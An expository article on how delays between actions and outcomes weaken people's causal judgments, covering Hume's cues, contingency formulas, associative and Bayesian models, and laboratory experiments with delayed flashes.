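# How a delay between action and outcome affects human judgments of cause

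## What people judge when they judge a cause

A room lights up the moment someone flicks the switch, but a pill takes about half an hour to have an effect that the person who swallowed it can feel. Both the flick and the pill are causes, but they differ in action-outcome delay, the time between an action and its outcome. Psychologists who study causal judgment (how people decide what causes what, and how strongly) have found that when an outcome follows an action by even a few seconds, people often rate the action as a weaker cause than if the outcome had been immediate, and sometimes conclude that it is not a cause at all. People tend to judge more accurately when they know how long the cause should take to work.

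Most people have some idea how long a familiar cause takes to produce its effect. In the doctoral thesis *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning*, Buehner (2002) asked 54 people online how long they would expect a light to take to come on after they flicked the switch, and an elevator to arrive after they pressed the button. The median answer was zero seconds for the light and thirty for the elevator. People also reason from such expectations. In *Time in Causal Structure Learning* (2018), Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who presses "power" on a television remote and sees the stereo come on. She wonders whether she has picked up the wrong remote. If the television then comes on too, she may decide that both devices respond to the same signal, or she may look for another reason why the stereo started. She could not draw these inferences from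 a count of presses and outcomes alone, because it leaves out when things happened.

### Hume's cues

The modern experiments start from a question the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked about what a person observes when one thing causes another. In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume considered a moving body that strikes another and sets it going. The only relations he could find in the collision were that the bodies touch and that the first moves before the second. But one event can happen right beside another and just before it without causing it, so causation must involve more than these two relations.

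For Hume, repetition supplied much of what was missing. Later in the *Treatise*, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, he requires that cause and effect be close in space and time, that the cause come first, and that the effect regularly follow the cause, which he calls a "constant union". He adds that this regularity is chiefly what makes the relation causal.

The pill is consistent with Hume's requirement of closeness if intermediate causes connect it to its effect. Hume held that when a cause seems distant from its effect, people who look into the matter commonly find a chain of causes, each close to the next, and presume that one exists where they cannot find it. The pill dissolves, the drug enters the blood, and so on until the patient feels something. By another of Hume's rules, an object that has existed for some time, complete in every respect, without producing an effect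 cannot be that effect's sole cause. Anyone who follows this rule will treat a delay between action and outcome as evidence that the action was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

Psychologists still use Hume's cues under newer names. According to another psychology thesis, Greville's *Beyond Contiguity* (2011), most contemporary theories recognize temporal order, contingency and contiguity as the main cues to causality. Contingency is the successor to Hume's regular union, and temporal contiguity is closeness in time, which a delay reduces. Unlike the other two, order does not come in degrees. According to Bramley and colleagues, order strictly limits what could have caused what, since an effect cannot precede its cause, and the exact timing provides further evidence about the possibilities that remain.

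### Contingency and its formula

Hume wrote as though the union between cause and effect were perfect: the same cause always produces the same effect. Pills sometimes fail, and headaches sometimes lift without one. Psychologists therefore work with a difference between two probabilities, written ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the probability of the outcome when the action has occurred, and the second is its probability when the action has not. Suppose a person watches a screen that shows the outline of a triangle. The triangle lights up from time to time, and she may press a key whenever she likes. An observer divides the session into forty short intervals and sorts them.

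| | Triangle lights up | Triangle stays dark | Total | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with a press | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Intervals without a press | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

Here ΔP = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A positive value suggests that the action produces the outcome, and a negative value suggests that the action prevents it. When ΔP is zero, the outcome occurs equally often with or without the action.

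The bottom row matters as much as the top one. If the triangle had also lit up in fifteen of the twenty intervals without a press, there would still be fifteen pairings of press and light, but ΔP would be zero. People do take some account of this. In *Selectional processes in causality judgment*, Shanks (1989) had 24 volunteers press a computer's space bar and judge its effect on a similar triangle. In two conditions, the triangle lit up after half of the presses. Volunteers rated the space bar's effect lower when the triangle also lit up half the time without a press than when it never did. Closeness in time cannot explain the difference, because the light followed a press that worked just as promptly in both conditions.

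The table shows a known weakness of ΔP as a measure of strength. Of the twenty intervals with a press, about five would have had a light anyway, going by the rate in the bottom row. The press could make a difference only in the other fifteen, and it did so in ten of them. On this reasoning, its strength is 10/15, or about 0.67. In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng turned this argument into a general formula, which divides ΔP by 1 − P(outcome | no action) for a cause that produces its outcome. Here that gives 0.50/0.75. Buehner, who has worked with Cheng, regards her formula as the standard for assessing human reasoning. He reports that even her critics accept it as a standard, though they dispute whether people's judgments follow it. When the outcome never occurs without the action, as in many experiments on delay, the divisor is 1 and the two measures agree.

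### Deciding what goes with what

Either formula needs a completed table, and in much of the research on contingency the experimenter fills it in. Buehner and Cheng, for example, gave participants fictitious laboratory reports, each stating whether one rat had received a vaccine and whether it had developed the disease, so participants did not have to work out which vaccination went with which illness. Outside such studies, people encounter a stream of events and must sort them themselves. Buehner argues that psychologists had largely overlooked this earlier step.

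The step is so easy with a light switch that nobody notices taking it, but it is hard with a pill. In the half hour before the headache lifts, the patient may have drunk a cup of coffee, opened a window and lain down. She has to decide whether to put the relief in the row for the pill or the row for everything else. She also has to decide how long the headache must persist before she counts the pill as a failure, which requires some idea of how long pills take to work.

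Mistakes at this step can hide a real effect. Suppose the triangle in the table responds two seconds late, and the woman at the keyboard assigns five of the fifteen lights that belong with her presses to intervals that had no press and would otherwise have had no light. She now counts ten lights in twenty intervals with a press and ten in twenty without. Her ΔP is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, although the key works as well as before.

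### The kind of cause and the particular case

People can make two kinds of judgment about a cause. A general causal judgment is about whether, and how strongly, events of one kind cause events of another, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. A single-case attribution is about which particular event caused a particular outcome, such as what gave one patient his tumor.

A person can be right that one thing causes another in general but wrong that it did so in a particular case. Buehner describes a non-smoker who takes up smoking one day and is diagnosed with lung cancer the next. A friend who blames the new habit is right that smoking causes lung cancer, but he ignores the interval, which is too short for smoking to be the cause here. The disease takes far longer than a day to develop, so something else must be responsible, perhaps twenty years of work in a coal mine.

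The triangle table has the same gap. Someone who knows that ΔP is 0.50 knows that about five of the fifteen lights that followed a press would have come on anyway, but the table doesn't show which five. To judge whether a press caused a particular light, she needs facts about that light, and its timing is often the best one available. If she knows that the key works at once, a light that comes on three seconds after a press is probably one of the five.

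Delay can therefore affect the two judgments in different ways. A general judgment draws on many occasions, so a person can link some outcomes to the wrong event and still be roughly right about the cause, whereas a single such error makes an attribution wrong because it concerns only one occasion. Few experiments have asked the same people for both judgments. Robert Siegler and Robert Liebert did so with children in 1974, using a light bulb, a computer with flashing lights and a device into which the experimenter inserted cards. Each time the bulb lit, the child said whether the computer or the card had lit it. At the end the child said which of them had done so "overall", but did not estimate the strength of either cause.

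### How experimenters ask the question

Most laboratory studies of delay ask for a general judgment and use one of two kinds of task. In a free-operant task, people act whenever they like and outcomes arrive in a continuous stream. The name comes from research on animal learning, where an "operant" is an action that an animal produces of its own accord. In the space-bar experiments, for example, Shanks told participants that the triangle could light up when they pressed the bar and could also light up by itself. Shanks advised them to press some of the time and refrain some of the time, so that they could compare the two. Each problem lasted two or three minutes.

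The computer divided the time into one-second intervals. The triangle lit up at the end of an interval with one probability if the participant had pressed the key during it, and with another if she had not. In one condition, which had 120 intervals, these probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25, as in the table above. The sixteen students who worked on that problem pressed about 47 times on average, so a typical student would have seen about 35 flashes from intervals with a press and 18 from intervals without one. The participants could not see the intervals, only a triangle that flashed now and then while they pressed a key.

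Presses are easy to count, but the absence of a press has no natural length, so ten seconds without one could be one occasion of not pressing or ten. Experimenters can use the concealed intervals to count these occasions, but participants do not know where the intervals begin and end. Buehner points out that participants have no reason to suppose that the light can flash at most once a second, so the ΔP that an experimenter programs may differ from the one that participants work out. In his own main conditions he avoided this problem by dropping the intervals and letting the outcome occur only when a press triggered it.

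In a discrete-trial task, the experimenter divides the session into marked episodes to make clear which outcome belongs with which action. In earlier experiments, Shanks had people judge how far firing a shell at a tank caused it to blow up, with tight limits on when they could respond. Each shot is one trial, which adds one to a single cell of the table depending on whether the tank explodes. Buehner and Cheng's rats work the same way on paper. Such trials are less like ordinary life, where nobody announces that an episode has ended, but they are useful for studying delay because they largely remove the problem of matching outcomes to actions. If ratings fall with delay in a free-operant task but hold up in a task with clearly marked trials, the fall is probably due to difficulty matching outcomes to actions.

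The question at the end is much the same in both. Shanks asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 "the extent to which pressing the SPACE BAR caused the triangle to light up". He told them that 100 meant pressing always caused the light and 0 meant it had no effect, but he did not say what the numbers in between meant. A participant who had seen exactly the events in the table could defend an answer of 50, which is ΔP, 67, which is Cheng's measure, or 75, which is the percentage of presses that the light followed.

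Buehner used a more exact question in some of his experiments. Participants first said whether clicking a button had any causal relation to the outcome, and a "no" scored zero. Those who said "yes" then imagined that nobody else was operating the light and estimated how often it would come on if they clicked 100 times. This wording excludes the other causes, so it fits Cheng's measure better than it fits ΔP. Because participants make a forecast about many clicks, they are still judging the general relation and not the cause of any one flash.

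People use these scales very differently. In Shanks's condition with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, students' ratings had a standard deviation of about 29 points on a 100-point scale, so a rating of 60 from one person means little by itself. Experimenters can interpret a difference between average ratings under two conditions that share the same probabilities and differ only in the delay. Shanks had every participant rate every condition, in random order, so that each person's rating of a slow key could be compared with the same person's rating of a prompt one.

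## Theories of why a delay should weaken a causal judgment

Suppose two keys light a lamp equally often, but one lights it at once and the other four seconds later. ΔP depends only on how often the outcome occurs with and without the action, so someone who judges by ΔP and matches every light to the right press will rate the keys equally. Yet people often rate the slow key lower. One explanation is that a late outcome is weaker evidence even when the person connects it with the right action. Another is that the late outcome is equally good evidence, but the person counts it as having occurred without the action. More late outcomes should eventually make up the difference if each is only weaker evidence, whereas someone who miscounts them will keep doing so until she learns how long the key takes.

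### Associative learning

The idea that delayed outcomes produce weaker learning comes from research on animal conditioning. In 1987 Shanks and Anthony Dickinson proposed that a causal judgment reflects only the strength of an association, a mental link between cause and effect. The link strengthens when the two occur together and weakens when the cause occurs alone. On this view, people judge by the link's current strength, without keeping a record of past events.

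Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known formula for how such a link changes in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between one cue, such as a key press, and the outcome, and ΔV is how much a single trial changes it. α and β determine how fast learning happens and depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs on the trial and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, or how strongly the learner expects the outcome, so the bracketed term, λ − ΣV, measures surprise. If αβ is 0.2 and the outcome follows every press, the first press raises V from 0 to 0.2, the second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and after ten presses V is about 0.89.

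The Rescorla-Wagner rule has no term for time. It represents only whether the outcome occurred on a trial, so the theorist has to decide beforehand whether a light that comes on four seconds after a key press belongs to that press's trial. If it does, the rule assigns that key the same associative strength, V, as a key that turns on the light immediately. Buehner notes that with a single cue, and with equal learning rates for the presence and absence of the outcome, V eventually settles at ΔP (the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without it), which also ignores delay.

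Shanks and Dickinson therefore also assumed that each pairing adds less strength the longer the delay, an assumption they said all associative accounts of the time shared. They conceded that these accounts seldom specified the interval over which an association could form. The simplest way to add the assumption to the rule is to lower αβ for late outcomes. With αβ at 0.05 instead of 0.2 (both values invented for illustration), V after ten presses is about 0.40 instead of 0.89, but after fifty it is about 0.92. A delay then slows learning without lowering the strength it can eventually reach, so with enough practice the key with the delayed outcome should catch up with the key with the prompt one.

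The account also implies that beliefs about the device matter only if they come from earlier associations. Two people who see the same sequence of presses and lights should form the same impression, even if they have been told different things about the wiring. If two causes differ only in delay, the one with the shorter delay should always seem at least as strong.

Research on taste aversion in animals casts doubt on this last claim. In the 1960s John Garcia and his colleagues gave animals something with a new flavor, such as saccharin-sweetened water, and later made them ill with a drug or X-rays. The animals associated the illness with the flavor, and not with a competing signal such as a flashing light, even when the illness came 75 minutes after the flavor. Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, cite a review that puts the longest delay at which animals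 can learn from food-related cues at around 24 hours. Garcia's group suggested that animals have a built-in bias to link tastes and smells with internal illness. Such a bias would help them avoid slow-acting poisons.

Shanks accommodated such findings in 1993 by allowing the effect of delay to differ between tasks, so that learning might decline steeply with delay in one task and hardly at all in another. Buehner objects that associative theory gives no way to predict how long a delay can be in a given task before learning suffers. If researchers can set the slope after seeing the results, they can fit almost any decline.

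In 1995, Glenn Schafe and colleagues reported a result that the associative account cannot fit, even if the slope relating delay to learning is set after the fact. Their rats failed to associate a new taste with illness when the illness followed after ten seconds, and learned the connection only when the delay was at least fifteen minutes. The associative account requires more learning at the shorter delay. Buehner was surprised that the paper had attracted so little attention and knew of no proposal for changing the theory to fit it. Rats and poison are a special case, so the result shows little about how people judge whether pressing a key caused a light to come on, but it does establish that an outcome can come too soon for learning.

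### Expected delays

In a 1986 review, the judgment researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth allowed that an outcome can come too soon to seem caused by an action. They argued that closeness in time mainly directs a person's attention to a contingency, which then provides the evidence for a causal relation. When cause and effect lie far apart, the person needs something else to connect them, such as knowledge of the intervening steps. For example, people can link sexual intercourse to a birth nine months later only if they know some human biology, and without that knowledge they may never notice the relation.

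Buehner calls this the knowledge mediation hypothesis and illustrates it with a person who presses a button and sees a green light come on a minute later. If she thinks the button is an ordinary electrical switch, she will conclude that the circuit is broken or that someone else turned the light on. If the button is at a pedestrian crossing, she will conclude that her press worked, because she knows that crossing lights change after a delay. But if the crossing light turns green the instant she presses, she will probably think that it was about to change anyway, or that another pedestrian had already pressed the button.

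On this hypothesis, a delay counts against a cause only when it differs from the delay people expect. Testing it against the associative account requires varying both the actual delay and what people believe about it. Ratings that depend only on the actual delay would fit the associative account, while different ratings for the same delay under different beliefs would count against it. Buehner pointed out in 2002 that the earlier experiments on adults could not settle the matter because people in them would expect an immediate effect. Shanks and his co-authors had raised this possibility about their own 1989 experiments with the triangle on a computer screen, suggesting that participants might take "causes" to mean "causes immediately" because computers usually respond immediately.

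The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, people who expect a delay do not rate the cause lower because of it, but they would rate it just as highly if the outcome came promptly. In the stronger form, they rate the cause lower if the outcome comes either earlier or later than expected. Ratings that stay high despite a delay are compatible with both forms. Only ratings that fall when the outcome comes early support the stronger form. Both forms would be wrong if people who fully expected the delay still rated the cause lower because of it.

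The hypothesis also needs to explain where expected delays come from. Buehner raises a related objection to the stricter view that nobody can infer a causal relation without knowing a mechanism behind it. On that view, people would have to know that a relation is causal before they could discover that it is, so they could never learn their first cause. Einhorn and Hogarth can partly avoid this circularity because, on their account, people notice prompt relations without special knowledge. A child who has learned that a ball rolls down a slope and that a bell rings when hit can use those prompt steps to understand why a bell rings seconds after someone lets go of a ball. A slow cause with hidden steps, such as an infection, remains hard to discover this way.

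Buehner and May (2009) also note in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* that the knowledge mediation account specifies when a delay should weaken a causal judgment, but not what goes wrong in the reasoning of someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Attribution shift

To fill that gap, Buehner and May suggest that people use something like a time window to decide which events go together, an idea they credit to Shanks and Dickinson's 1987 paper. If the outcome falls inside the window that follows the action, people attribute it to the action. If it falls outside, they attribute it to the background, meaning any other causes at work. This is the attribution shift, in which a late outcome counts against its true cause and in favor of something else.

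In an invented example, a woman presses a key once every ten seconds for two minutes, making twelve presses. Each press has a 0.75 probability of producing a flash, and nothing else produces one, so she can expect nine flashes. If she divides the two minutes into two-second intervals, twelve of the sixty intervals contain a press and forty-eight do not.

| Delay of the flash | Length of the counting window | Flashes in intervals with a press | Flashes in intervals without a press | ΔP |
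|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 9 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.75 |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 of 12 | 9 of 48 | −0.19 |
| 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, each flash lowers ΔP in two ways, because it is missing from the intervals with a press and appears in the intervals without one. The key works as well as ever, but ΔP is now negative, as if pressing the key prevented flashes. Under the associative account, a late pairing would instead have added a little to the key's strength. A longer window corrects the error, and a person who knew that the key took about four seconds to work would have reason to choose one.

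The direction of the error is easier to predict than its size, because the size of the negative value depends on how she divides up the time without a press. If she treats each gap between presses as one occasion, the nine late flashes give 0/12 − 9/12 = −0.75.

Experimenters can test whether people attribute late outcomes to the background by asking them to estimate how likely the outcome is with the action and without it. If they do, a delay should lower the first estimate and raise the second. If people misattribute enough outcomes, a real cause should seem to prevent its own effect. Practice should not help, because people would misattribute the additional late outcomes too. Showing people beforehand that the background produces nothing by itself should help, since they would then have less reason to attribute the late outcomes to it.

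An associative theory can reproduce much of this pattern. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue gains less strength when the other cues present are already strong, and theorists usually count the background as a cue. If an outcome that comes too late to strengthen the press strengthens the background instead, the press loses strength and may even come to seem preventive. Buehner and May admit that with this addition the two theories make nearly identical predictions. They think the clearest remaining difference is in the effect of practice. In their experiments, longer exposure to a delayed cause did not improve people's judgments, but earlier exposure to an ineffective background did.

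Shanks and Dickinson had rejected the attribution-shift idea after a test in which participants alternated between a key that produced a flash at once and one that took four seconds. The researchers reasoned that if participants treated the late flashes as occurring without a press of either key, those flashes should lower ΔP for both keys. But participants rated the prompt key higher than keys in a comparison condition where neither was slow. Buehner and May think the researchers overlooked a simpler possibility, that participants attributed some of the slow key's flashes to the prompt key. The original report did not include the timing of the presses and flashes, so this is a guess. If it is right, a late outcome can strengthen a rival cause as well as the background.

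The rival cause may even be another press of the same key. Suppose the woman presses every three seconds, forty times in two minutes, and the flashes still come four seconds late. The flash from each press then arrives one second after the following press. With a two-second window, she credits every flash to the press just before it and none to the background. The first press gets no flash, and the last one's flash arrives after the session ends, so she counts about 29 flashes over forty presses. ΔP is about 0.73, almost exactly right, so she would judge accurately how well the key works even though she attributes every flash to the wrong press.

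In the same example, a shorter delay can weaken the judgment more than a longer one. If the key took 2.5 seconds, each flash would fall in the one-second gap between the end of one window and the next press, and the key would seem to do nothing. People do not press this regularly, so the difference would be less clear in practice. But it follows that how often people act can keep a delay from weakening their general judgment, and that a high rating for a slow key does not prove that they matched each outcome to the press that caused it.

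A longer window would not let the woman credit each flash to the right press. With presses three seconds apart, a five-second window extends past the next press, so each flash falls within the windows of two presses, one made a second earlier and the other four seconds earlier. To choose between them, she needs to know which delay is more likely.

### Sharing credit in continuous time

Many formal models of causal reasoning cannot explain why a delay should weaken a causal judgment. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues discuss the causal Bayesian network in *Intervening in Time*. This is a diagram in which arrows join causes to effects and each arrow has a probability. The network includes the assumption that causes come before their effects, but not how long before. It suits data from separate trials, such as a clinical study in which doctors measure every patient's blood pressure at a fixed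 time after treatment. The study's designers need to know roughly how long the treatment takes to work so that they can choose that time. Someone trying a medicine on herself has no fixed measurement time, and the effects of one dose may overlap with those of the next.

*Causal induction in time* (Gong, 2023) presents a model for events that unfold continuously. It replaces the sharp-edged window with a probability distribution over possible delays, f(d), which is high at delays the person thinks likely and low at others. Gong mostly uses gamma distributions, whose average and width a modeler can set separately. One of these, the exponential distribution, is highest immediately after the action and declines steadily from there.

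In one version of the model, outcomes arrive at a certain base rate, and each action temporarily raises the rate. The rates from independent sources simply add up. The credit that an action deserves for one particular outcome is therefore its share of the total rate at that moment:

credit = w·f(d) / (base rate + w·f(d))

Here d is the time since the action, and w is the probability that the action produces the outcome at all. The formula follows from Gong's model if the rise in the rate after an action equals w times the probability density of the delay.

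Suppose, again with invented numbers, that w is 0.75, that other causes produce 0.05 outcomes per second (one every twenty seconds on average), and that an outcome occurs four seconds after an action. If the person expects exponential delays with a mean of one second, f(4) is about 0.018 per second, so the action contributes 0.75 × 0.018 ≈ 0.014 and its credit is 0.014/0.064, or about 22%. If she expects a mean delay of four seconds, f(4) is about 0.092, so the action contributes about 0.069 and its credit is 58%. The other entries in this table use the same w and base rate.

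| The outcome arrives after | Exponential, mean 1 second | Exponential, mean 4 seconds | Narrow gamma, mean 4 seconds, standard deviation 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 85% | 74% | under 1% |
| 4 seconds | 22% | 58% | 86% |
| 8 seconds | under 1% | 34% | 2% |

A longer expected delay does not by itself make an early outcome suspicious. In the middle column, a person expects exponentially distributed delays with a mean of four seconds, yet she still gives the action more credit when the outcome comes at one second than at four. An early outcome counts heavily against the action only in the last column, where she is confident that the delay will be close to four seconds. The stronger form of knowledge mediation therefore requires fairly precise expectations, and a vague idea that the cause is slow would support only the weaker form.

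The same approach applies to the woman who pressed every three seconds, with each press's contribution added to the denominator. If she expects exponential delays with a mean of four seconds, the latest press, one second before the flash, gets about 45% of the credit, and the true cause, four seconds before, gets about 21%. If she expects the narrow distribution, the true cause gets about 84%. Her attribution therefore depends entirely on the delays she expects, which hardly mattered for her general judgment.

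If the base rate is zero and there is only one action to consider, that action gets 100% of the credit whatever the delay, provided that a delay of that length is possible. In this model, a delay can reduce the credit only when something else might have produced the outcome. In many experiments nothing else does, but participants do not know this. Buehner and May, for example, told participants that unseen aircraft might be dropping bombs, although none ever did. The model could not explain the result if people were sure that no other cause existed and still gave an action less credit for a late outcome.

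Gong also describes a second version, which weighs every possible account of which event caused which. If each of nine flashes could have come from either the key or the background, there are 2⁹ = 512 accounts. This version can include the rule that one press produces at most one flash. Under that rule, if no other flash follows, the background can have caused the flash only if the press failed, which happens a quarter of the time when w is 0.75. The calculation then compares 0.75 × f(4) with 0.05 × 0.25, and the press's credit for the flash rises from 22% to about 52%, or from 58% to about 85%. A person who knows that each press produces at most one flash therefore has good reason to discount a delayed flash less.

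The model predicts a preference for short delays even when the person has no idea how long the cause takes to work. Gong gives two reasons. First, delays cannot be less than zero but have no upper limit, so their distributions tend to have a long tail on the right. With a mean of four seconds, for example, a delay of two seconds is usually more probable than one of six, unless the distribution is narrow. Second, a person who does not know what to expect has to allow for more variation around long delays than around short ones, which makes any particular long delay less probable.

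Gong checked these arguments by simulating streams of events and calculating how strongly each stream favored a causal link over background alone. The evidence for a link weakened as the average delay grew from 10 to 30 units of time and as the delays varied more. When the model started from an expected delay of about 20 units, it favored a cause that took 20 units over one that took 10. This preference was smaller than the model's preference for the 10-unit cause when the expected delay was about 10, so short delays kept an advantage. Theories of associative learning have to assume this advantage, but here it follows from the probability calculations.

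People may not do anything like this calculation. The number of stories in the second version doubles with each additional outcome, and in Gong's experiments an algorithm that used simulation and a few local summaries matched people's judgments better than the full calculation did. Gong also warns that Bayesian models, which include these, can fit a great many results because the modeler chooses the starting assumptions. They are more useful as a standard for what the evidence supports than as a description of the steps people go through. Predictions that hold across many starting assumptions, such as the one about a base rate of zero, are the strongest test.

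### Memory and the spacing of outcomes

The explanations so far assume that the person remembers her action when the outcome arrives. Drawing on a review of conditioning research, Zhang and Rottman distinguish two other reasons why a delay might slow learning. One is that memory of the cause decays. By the time her arthritis flares up in the evening, a patient may no longer remember whether she took a pill that morning. Or she may be able to remember if someone asks, but not think of the pill when the pain starts. Either failure would impair learning, whether she learns by adjusting the strength of an association or by keeping a tally of cases, because she would record the case incorrectly or not record it.

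The other reason is interference from intervening events, the other possible causes that occur between the action and its outcome. A longer delay allows more of them. If rival causes occur at random at a rate of 0.05 per second, the chance of at least one is about 18% within four seconds and about 63% within twenty. Interference is closely related to attribution shift because the rival causes weaken the judgment, not the passage of time itself.

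An experimenter can separate memory decay from interference by holding the delay constant and varying how much happens during it. If memory decay weakens the causal judgment, an empty delay should weaken it about as much as a busy one of the same length. If interference weakens it, an empty delay should have little effect, however long it lasts. The test is imperfect because intervening events may also distract people from the action and so make them forget it. Researchers have generally not regarded memory as important in experiments with delays of a few seconds, but it is harder to ignore when the outcome comes hours later.

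In 2000 the psychologists C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that how well an animal learns in conditioning depends on the ratio of the delay to the time between outcomes, not on the delay alone. Under this principle, called time-scale invariance, an animal that receives food four seconds after it presses a lever, with forty seconds between deliveries, should learn as well as one that waits forty seconds for food that comes every four hundred, because the ratio is one to ten in both cases. If the delay grows while the time between outcomes stays the same, the animal should learn less well.

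Simple memory decay does not fit this claim. If an animal's memory of pressing the lever fades at a fixed rate, it will lose more of that memory in forty seconds than in four, no matter how far apart the deliveries are. The credit formula does fit it, because the credit stays the same when every time is multiplied by the same factor. If every time is ten times longer, the base rate falls from 0.05 to 0.005 per second, the expected mean delay rises from one second to ten, and the outcome arrives after forty seconds instead of four. Both the base rate and w·f(d) shrink tenfold, so the credit is still 22%. Gong uses this reasoning to explain an experiment in which people judged slow causes as accurately as fast ones. The delays in the slow condition were twice as long, but so were the periods of observation, which made the unrelated outcomes half as frequent.

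The calculation gives the same credit only because it stretches the expected delay along with everything else. People's expectations about familiar devices may not stretch. Someone who believes that a keyboard works within a fraction of a second will find a forty-second delay implausible even if the flashes are several minutes apart, and if the mean in the formula stays at one second, the credit falls from 22% to almost nothing. The ratio claim taken alone implies that this person's rating should not change, while knowledge mediation implies that it should fall sharply. To test between the two, an experimenter would have to stretch both the delay and the spacing, first on a device that people believe is instantaneous and then on one whose speed they cannot guess.

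## Experiments in which the outcome comes late

In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte turned Hume's colliding bodies into a laboratory display. He painted lines on disks and rotated them behind a slit, so that viewers saw one small shape slide up to another and stop, and the second move off along the same path. According to Buehner, viewers could not help seeing the first shape launch the second, although they knew both were only drawings. If the second shape paused before it set off, the impression vanished and the shape seemed to move by itself.

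Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues (2013) report in *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* that a pause of half a second or less can stop adults from seeing a collision as causal. They also describe an earlier study, led by Schlottmann, in which children chose the picture that best fitted each display. Three-year-olds already matched a collision without a delay to a picture of a man who had kicked a ball, but only five-year-olds were as reliable at recognizing delayed displays as non-causal as they were at recognizing causal ones. The younger children often saw a cause in the delayed displays too, partly because they tended to see causes in general.

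Michotte's viewers reported what a single event looked like. When people press a key for two minutes and judge dozens of events together, the delays that affect their judgments are seconds long.

### The late flash

Most later work on such delays builds on a 1989 paper by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson. In their free-operant task, each press of the space bar had a 0.75 probability of making a triangle flash, and the triangle never flashed without a press. The flash came at once in some conditions and up to sixteen seconds late in others. In control conditions, pressing had no effect on the triangle. Ratings of the space bar as a cause of the flash fell steadily as the delay grew.

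When the flash is delayed, people might rate the key lower only because they press it less often and so see fewer presses that lead to flashes. Shanks describes two experiments that addressed this problem. In one, the session ended after 25 presses instead of after two minutes, and a delay still lowered ratings. In the other, people pressed about equally often whatever the delay, yet ratings fell as the delay increased from 0 to 4, 8 and 16 seconds.

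Later writers differ on how long the delay can be before people fail to detect the relation. Buehner says that participants could no longer tell the working key from a useless one after more than two seconds. Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013), in *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, write that a two-second delay lowered ratings and that delays of more than four seconds eliminated any perception of a cause. Shanks and Dickinson (1991), two of the original researchers, report in *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity* that participants rated the working key significantly above the useless one at delays of zero and two seconds, but not at four seconds or more. "More than two" and "four or more" therefore describe the same result, because the researchers apparently tested no delay between two and four seconds.

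The delay beyond which ratings no longer differ significantly from a control is not a fixed limit of human judgment, because a statistical test can miss a real difference. When Shanks and Dickinson repeated the experiment with delays of 0, 2 and 4 seconds, twelve raters were enough to show a significant difference from the control at all three. For the control, the computer followed each two-minute problem by replaying the same flashes at the same moments, so pressing the key had no effect on them. Delay lowered the ratings of the working key, while ratings of the replayed flashes stayed low throughout.

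The raters' key presses suggest how they could still detect the relation at four seconds.

| Delay of the flash | Presses per minute, working key | Average time from the latest press to a flash, working key | Average time from the latest press to a flash, replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | none | 9.65 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 21.1 | 1.69 seconds | 5.18 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 22.8 | 2.33 seconds | 8.95 seconds |

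With a four-second delay, people pressed about once every 2.6 seconds, so they had usually pressed again before a flash arrived. On average, the latest press came 2.33 seconds before the flash, and often it had not caused it. But the working key could never produce a flash more than four seconds after the latest press. Anyone who stopped pressing for five seconds would have seen the flashes stop if the key worked, but continue in the replay. A person who noticed this could tell the two problems apart without knowing which press had caused which flash.

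Shanks and Dickinson had another twelve people play for points instead of giving ratings. Players gained three points for each flash and lost one for each press. A press on the working key had a 0.75 chance of producing a flash, so it gained 1.25 points on average, whatever the delay. Players pressed this key much more than the useless one when the flash was immediate, but at delays of two and four seconds they pressed the two about equally and missed points they could have earned. Shanks and Dickinson note that pressing gained points only if it raised the chance of a flash by more than a third, so a player who believed that the key had a weak effect had good reason to stop. The raters had no points at stake and could report a weak effect as a number.

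Other laboratories have found the same decline. Buehner reports that Phil Reed found it in 1992 and 1999 with a similar task. *Stimulus control and delayed outcomes in a human causality judgement task* (Reed, 2023) describes an online experiment in which 150 volunteers used a space bar that worked half the time. They rated the bar lower as a cause when the triangle appeared three seconds late than when it appeared at once, but higher than when the triangle did not appear at all.

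People can also learn relations between events without trying to judge them, and a delay of about a second may not impair this learning. Schmidt and De Houwer (2012), in *Does temporal contiguity moderate contingency learning in a speeded performance task?*, showed people a nonsense word followed by the name of a color, and asked them to press the key for that color as fast as possible. Each nonsense word usually came before the same color. People responded faster to the usual pairings, by about the same amount whether the color name appeared 200, 700 or 1,200 milliseconds after the nonsense word. Schmidt and De Houwer also cite a study in which people learned which tone followed which key press when the tone came after one second, but not when it came after two. Neither task asked participants to look for a cause, so we can't tell from these results how they would have rated one.

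### Delay and success rate together

A rating of a cause should reflect how often the action works. A delay could lower every rating by the same amount, or it could make good and poor causes harder to distinguish. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) tested these possibilities by varying both probability and delay. Ninety-one students clicked a button that lit a triangle with a probability of 0.75 or 0.50, after a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds. Each student spent two minutes on each of the six combinations. The triangle also lit up by itself at a random moment in every ten-second period, so the students had another possible explanation for any flash.

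The delay and the success rate both had large effects on the ratings. Partial eta-squared, which estimates the share of variation associated with one factor after setting the others aside, was 37% for the delay and 31% for the success rate. The two factors also interacted, as the students distinguished the better button from the poorer one more sharply when the triangle responded at once than when it responded after two or five seconds.

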